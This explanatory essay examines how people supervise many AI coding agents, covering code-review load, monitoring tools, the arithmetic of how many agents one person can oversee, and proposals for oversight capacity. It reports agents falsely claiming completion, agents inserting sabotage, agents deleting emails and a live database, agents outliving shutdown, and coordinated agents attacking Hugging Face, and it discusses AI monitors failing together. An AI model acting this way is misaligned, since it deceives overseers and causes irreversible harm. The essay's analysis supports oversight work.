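People who stop approving each action may still supervise. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns and more experienced users in about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, since Anthropic found that people interrupt more often when a task is complex.

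People interrupted most often, in 32 percent of cases, to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic adds that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

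The developers Long and colleagues interviewed often discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. They watched for small signs, such as an animated icon that stopped moving. Questions and errors needed an immediate response but were the signals developers were most likely to miss. They often missed an update from one agent when they turned to deal with another, even briefly.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to make watching agents easier and tested it in August 2026 with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running several agents. Each developer worked on two small software projects of six tickets each, spending 20 minutes on one with the tool and 20 minutes on the other without it. The tool suggested which tickets could run at the same time, kept a record of each agent's work, and showed a board on which a card blinked when an agent needed attention.

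With the tool, developers completed 63 percent more tickets per minute, and the peak number of agents they ran at once rose from an average of 2.3 to 3.25. They also rated how well they noticed agents that had finished or needed them at 6.2 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. Planning and watching were therefore important limits on how many agents these developers could run, and better software eased those limits.

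The projects also limited how many agents anyone could use. Two of the six tickets involved the same file, and in another pair one ticket depended on the other, so a developer could run at most four agents at a time without risking conflicts. Fourteen of the 16 developers finished every ticket with the tool, so a longer list of independent tickets might have shown a larger benefit.

The tool did not significantly improve people's sense of control or their success in redirecting an agent. Some felt they understood the work less well because they no longer had to piece together what each agent had done. One described this as "giving up my internal representation". Even when people know that an agent needs help, they must be familiar with the code to know what to tell it.

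The researchers did not ask anyone to review code or merge changes, so their result shows how many agents people can keep busy when checking takes almost no time.

### Checking the results afterwards

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and by the end about 90 percent of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work.

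| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its goal, but the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Reviewers had commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests before, and afterwards they commented on about 65 of every 310. Because there were more reviewers, each one commented on roughly as many as before, and the median stayed at about three a month.

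Each person therefore did barely more thorough reviewing than before. The median reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without writing anything as before, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Checking was the limit in this company, but output still grew because the company accepted less human checking.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The effect of AI on output is also uncertain. Output doubled in the raw numbers, but the researchers' main estimate is that AI use itself multiplied it by about 1.5, and they consider the company an unusually favourable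 case. The study does not show how many agents each developer ran, so it measures the load on reviewers rather than how many agents one person supervises.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organizations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Another person formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate had been about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use. So some of the gap comes from who these people are or what they work on, but the drop since then is large.

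*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Some may have been small, safe changes, but quick approval is riskier when the author knows little about the code.

People seem to take longer to review AI-written changes. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. They also drew more comments, but not more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code. The two results point to different reasons for the longer reviews, but both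 suggest that a reviewer cannot get through AI-written changes any faster than human-written ones.

Reading speed explains only part of this. Long and colleagues cite a blog post that puts an agent's output at 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and a person's careful reading at 20 to 40. At those speeds, it would take three to ten people to keep up with one agent writing nonstop. But the median AI-written pull request in He and colleagues' study changed 66 lines, which takes about two or three minutes to read. The reviewer also has to work out whether the change does what it should and what else it might break, which can take much longer.

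People often miss defects in an agent's work. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent on tasks, some of which contained a defect that was easy to overlook. They fixed the defect in 10 of 36 such tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who said they often used agents did no better than the others.

Long and colleagues cite a study with worse results, in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage into their code. Ninety-four percent of the developers failed to detect it, and 56 percent still accepted the malicious code when a monitoring program explicitly warned them. Much of the failure came from developers barely reviewing the code. They were not necessarily supervising several agents, so there is little reason to expect someone supervising five to check better.

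Many reviewers now use AI to keep up with the volume of pull requests. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. A quarter used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13 percent used it to choose between pull requests. But the results do not show that AI review removes the problem of volume. Reviewers with more pull requests may be more likely to use AI, and most respondents also had to check whether the AI's comments were valid.

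AI review can still save time if people reserve their attention for the changes where a mistake would do the most damage. A wording fix on a help page may not need a human reviewer, but a change to how the software handles payments probably does. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, set targets for how thorough the remaining reviews should be, and track the code that no person has read.

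## Which lessons from supervising fleets apply to AI agents?

Sheridan's cycle, from planning through monitoring to learning, also fits a developer supervising several coding agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adapts the cycle to this work, with seven stages instead of five. But a remote assistant is finished with a robotaxi once it has passed the obstacle, while a developer still has to check what an agent produced, even if the agent never requested help.

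### Longer runs do not widen the span by themselves

As with trucks and taxis, the span depends on how often a unit needs a person and for how long. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its result takes 10 minutes to check, fan-out is 30 ÷ 10 + 1, or 4. If a newer agent works for 60 minutes and produces twice as much, which takes 20 minutes to check, fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1, which is still 4.

The newer agent works longer on its own, but the supervisor still cannot handle more agents at once. In an hour she can check six short results or three long ones, and either way she has checked three hours of agent work. She can supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than run time.

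| Agent's run | Time to check the result | Fan-out | Agent work checked per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 10 min | 4 | 3 hours |
| 60 min | 20 min | 4 | 3 hours |
| 60 min | 12 min | 6 | 5 hours |
| 60 min | 30 min | 3 | 2 hours |

Part of each check doesn't depend on the length of the run. If she spends two of the ten minutes remembering what she asked for, and only the other eight double, checking the longer result takes 18 minutes and fan-out rises slightly, to 4.3. But long runs waste more work when an agent goes wrong early. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of taking a wrong turn in any half hour, 19 percent of its hour-long runs will contain one. A supervisor who looks only at the end and discards every faulty run would lose almost twice as much work as with half-hour runs.

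Many developers already find it hard to check agents' work. In a survey of 203 developers described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83 percent agreed that agents reduced their workload, but 59 percent rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding. And 41 percent often saw agents report that they had finished when parts were missing or broken, so an agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking the work. The survey did not measure how checking time changes with the length of a run.

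### Agents often fail to ask

Supervision by exception works only if a unit detects that it needs help. Waymo's cars often request help when they could manage alone, but coding agents tend not to request help when they need it.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each task. For example, one database question asked about "quick" pit stops without defining the word. The agent had to discover each gap as it worked and ask a specific question about it, which another AI model answered in the role of a person. The table gives the range across four leading models of early 2026.

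| Type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps the agent asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 86–91% | 5–39% | 14–61% |
| Programming | 67–85% | 1–9% | 24–36% |

The test is harsh, because an agent that finds three of four gaps still fails, and the researchers kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking. Ordinary tasks often have no gaps, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is discouraging for supervisors who want to hear from their agents only when something is wrong.

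A silent guess also takes more of her time. If an agent asks, she might spend two minutes answering and ten checking the result. If it guesses wrong, she spends ten minutes finding the mistake and another ten checking the second attempt. Telling agents to ask more would not fully solve the problem, since only 26 to 57 percent of the questions in the test were relevant to a gap. Training looks more promising. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking well, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other.

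### Waiting costs less, and stopping can come too late

The half second that a signal takes to reach a robotaxi is irrelevant to an agent writing code. The supervisor's response time still matters, but an agent may have other work to do while it waits, unlike a robotaxi stuck behind a van. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. In one example, an agent building an online checkout needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If it has 40 minutes of other work and an answer takes 15, it loses no time by asking at once, but would be idle for 15 minutes if it asked only after finishing the other work.

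The agent can also search for the answer itself and withdraw its question if it succeeds. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that past records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 40 percent chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer, so the chance of success drops to 33 percent on the second search, 25 on the third and 17 on the fourth. At some point another search is no longer worth the agent's time.

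Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that ranks each agent by its own situation alone always gives the best order for answering questions, because the best order depends on the whole queue. In 864 simulated cases, their rule reduced average cost by 18 to 31 percent compared with three common rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that the agent knows what information is missing and that the person always answers correctly.

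Agents can also finish a task before anyone checks on them. If an agent deletes ten emails a second, a supervisor who takes half a minute to notice and stop it will lose 300 of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described how a machine can act so quickly and irrevocably that its user does not have the information to intervene before it has finished.

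Stopping safely is therefore easy for an agent that has only been writing a draft. It doesn't block a road and can wait for days. But pausing an agent doesn't undo an email it has sent, a payment it has made or a file it has deleted. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) mention an agent that deleted all the emails of Meta's alignment director as she watched, and a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database.

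Agents can also keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to all of them and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails. The two mine workers faced a similar danger when they tried to board trucks they thought had stopped for good, and the trucks restarted.

A software agent can stop safely just before an irreversible step, much as a vehicle can stop at the kerb. The company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, move files to a recycling bin before deleting them, and queue payments for approval. The supervisor can then pause the agent before the damage is done. These delays slow the service, and some actions, such as a trade at the current market price, lose their value if they wait.

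### Why pools help less

A pool of supervisors shortens the wait for help, but its members must understand each case quickly. Suppose two supervisors each have three agents that run for 30 minutes and then need 10 minutes of checking on average, with both times varying at random. A finished agent waits about six minutes for its own supervisor. If the two supervisors share all six agents, the wait falls to about three minutes. The time saved is lost if each check takes about a minute and a half longer because the supervisor did not set the task.

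A colleague could easily need more than that to understand half an hour of unfamiliar programming. Some questions have answers that only one person knows, such as which time zone a manager had in mind when ordering a sales report. A pool is better suited to narrow questions that need little background, such as whether an agent may install a particular program.

### Copies of one model share its faults

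A power cut can leave many driverless cars needing help at once. Agents that run on the same AI model can also fail together because they share its weaknesses, so a misleading instruction that fools one may fool hundreds. Stalled cars are easy to notice. But if a hundred agents misread the same tax rule, each may produce a plausible document, and the supervisor gets no surge of help requests to show that something is wrong.

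Agents that can exchange messages may also lead one another to cause harm. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The attack is one of the incidents that led California to sue OpenAI in November, according to Blycha and colleagues.

Shared faults also weaken AI systems that check other AI systems. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same actions, one in ten could get through. Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can make the same errors as the agents they assess. A company can reduce this risk by using a different model for the checks, though two models trained on similar material can still share a weakness. An ordinary program with fixed rules is a better choice.

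### Can human oversight keep up?

People who study AI agents disagree about what should happen when agents produce more work than people can check, and no side has much evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on human oversight of AI as either narrow experiments with artificial tasks or conceptual argument.

Some think supervision by exception can scale if software does most of the watching. *The CASE Framework* (2026) expresses this as an inequality: the variety of what the agents do must not exceed what people can handle multiplied by the gain from tools such as automated triage, summaries and AI monitors. If the number of actions is a rough measure of variety, a person who can judge 30 actions an hour needs tools that multiply her capacity by 100 to oversee 3,000 an hour.

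Some evidence points to large gains. Developers using Long and colleagues' tool finished tickets much faster, and Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Fewer requests might also improve the remaining human decisions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20 percent. When an AI guard sent the reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it sent 64 percent of the actions.

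That result follows directly from Turan's assumption about fatigue. Anthropic's testers did become less careful as requests added up, but they missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Real reviewers may therefore gain much less from a shorter queue. Turan's guard was also bad at filtering out safe actions, since it caught every dangerous action only by flagging nearly all the safe ones. The actions were deliberately difficult, so a guard would probably do better on routine work.

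Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that reading explanations and logs takes the same attention that long use of agents wears down. They also warn of a feedback loop in which agents trained on tired people's approvals may come to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewing related actions in one batch. These measures protect the quality of each decision but reduce the hours a person spends supervising.

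Others conclude that people cannot keep pace and that design or law must provide most of the control. Blycha and colleagues propose that a responsible person write the rules for an agent in advance, as clauses in a legal document that software can apply. The software checks each action before it happens and passes only the cases the rules do not settle to a person. They compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades are still hers, although she does not approve each one. One person can govern far more actions this way, just as companies have long managed large workforces by delegating limited authority.

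Railways offer good evidence for the general approach. Signallers could tolerate software they did not fully understand because the interlocking prevented it from setting conflicting routes. But nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do wrong, as engineers can with conflicting routes. Blycha and colleagues concede that an agent could stay under a price limit, deal only with approved customers and still mislead them. They propose an AI evaluator that refers doubtful cases to a person, which brings back the problems of shared faults and tired reviewers. They designed this system themselves and have not yet run the simulations meant to measure how well it works.

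Existing law also fits AI agents poorly. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that its oversight duties seem ill-suited to agents designed to work largely without people. This is a reason to rewrite the duties, but it doesn't settle whether better ones could work.

A third group would make reviewers' capacity a hard limit on how fast the agents may work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time a proper review takes, must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose five reviewers can each do four hours of careful checking a day, and each output needs 20 minutes. They can check 60 outputs a day. If the agents produce 90 that day, either 30 go unchecked or each gets only about 13 minutes.

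Reid and colleagues turn this into a procedure. An organization sets a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracks signs of overload such as queue length and the time spent on each approval. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organization has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Zoox similarly takes robotaxis off the road when its remote staff have too much to do.

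The limit can substantially reduce output. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If the reviewers had been fully occupied at the start, keeping to the earlier standard would have cut the company's later output by about half, and the researchers found no sudden drop in quality to justify that. A manager under pressure could also evade the limit by deciding that a proper review takes 10 minutes instead of 20. Planting known errors among the outputs, as Reid and colleagues suggest, would show whether reviewers still catch them at the faster pace.

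AI agents are hardest to slow down in work where speed matters most. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps reassigning tasks as the condition of military units changes. How much each officer must monitor depends on the system's rate of output, not the number of staff, and officers have the least time to intervene when events move fastest. A commander who pauses the system then may lose to an opponent who does not.

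The case for a hard limit is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. A company could let agents revise drafts freely but make payments and deletions only as fast as people can check them. Most of the agents' work would continue at full speed, and people would have time to catch mistakes in the rest.

People would still have to agree on which actions belong in the restricted group. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Under the same limit, people would have to check 80 actions instead of 38 if they followed the cautious reviewer's judgments, so the agents would wait for approval about twice as often.
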